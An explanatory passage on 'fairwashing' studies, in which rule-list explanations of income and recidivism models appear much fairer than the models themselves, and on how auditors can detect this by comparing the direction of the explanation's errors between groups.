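| Records | 32,561 people in the 1994 US census | 6,167 offenders in Florida, 2013–2014 |
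| Prediction | Income above $50,000 | Reoffending within two years |
| Groups compared | Men and women | White and black people |
| Unfairness of the black-box model | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Unfairness of the chosen rule list | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Fidelity of the chosen rule list | 90.8% | 74.8% |

The income result is more worrying than the recidivism result. The income rule list matched its model for about nine people in ten but was less than half as unfair. An auditing tool ranked sex as the second most important factor in the black-box model and the least important in the rule list. The recidivism list disagreed with its model for about one person in four, so anyone able to compare their decisions would have good reason to doubt the list.

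Explaining one decision at a time made the deception much easier. The researchers looked at 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected and whose neighbourhoods of similar people included men and women it treated unequally. With β = 0.9, LaundryML found a rule list for each woman that gave her the same result as the model and had an unfairness of zero in her neighbourhood. For each of 285 black people in the recidivism data, it found a list that matched the model's result and was at most half as unfair as the model.

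These results are less surprising than they sound, because a single explanation has 100% fidelity whenever it matches the model's output for that one person. For a rejected applicant, a rule that rejects everybody would have perfect fidelity and zero unfairness. An applicant who receives only one explanation has no way to notice this.

### Detecting a fairwashed explanation

*Fairwashing* also reported that the rule lists tended to have slightly lower fidelity for people outside the suing group. But in 2021 four of the same researchers found that such lists can also work for people they were not fitted to, and can even transfer from one black-box model to another. An auditor therefore cannot reliably expose a misleading list by testing it on new cases.

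In 2022, Shamsabadi and colleagues proposed a better test, which compares how an explanation's errors are distributed between groups. A simple inequality shows why this can work. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the shares of each group for whom the explanation and the model disagree. Since the explanation can change a group's rate of favourable results only by disagreeing with the model about some of its members,

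unfairness of the model − unfairness of the explanation ≤ *d*₁ + *d*₂

For the income data, the two rates of disagreement must add up to at least 0.13 − 0.058, or about 7 percentage points. A company can't make its explanation look much fairer than its model without introducing errors, and those errors have to favour the group that the model treats worse.

Suppose the lender's latest model refuses 50 of 100 applicants from N and 20 of 100 from elsewhere, a gap of 30 points. The lender could halve the gap in either of these ways:

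| | Refused from N | Refused from elsewhere | Fidelity for N | Fidelity elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 50 | 20 | – | – |
| Rule list A | 35 | 20 | 85% | 100% |
| Rule list B | 42 | 27 | 92% | 93% |

Both lists have an overall fidelity of 92.5%. List A accepts 15 people from N whom the model refused and makes no other errors, so comparing fidelity by group shows that its errors are all in N. List B accepts eight such people and refuses seven from elsewhere whom the model accepted. Its fidelity is almost the same for both groups, but its errors are all too lenient for N and too harsh for people from elsewhere. The auditor therefore has to check the direction of the errors as well as their number.

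An auditor who can make this comparison already has the model's decisions and can see the gap of 30 points. The gap alone doesn't prove that the model uses the district, since people in N might have higher debts. To find out, the auditor still has to rerun the model with altered files. The refused applicant usually can't do any of this and has only the explanation the lender chose to send.
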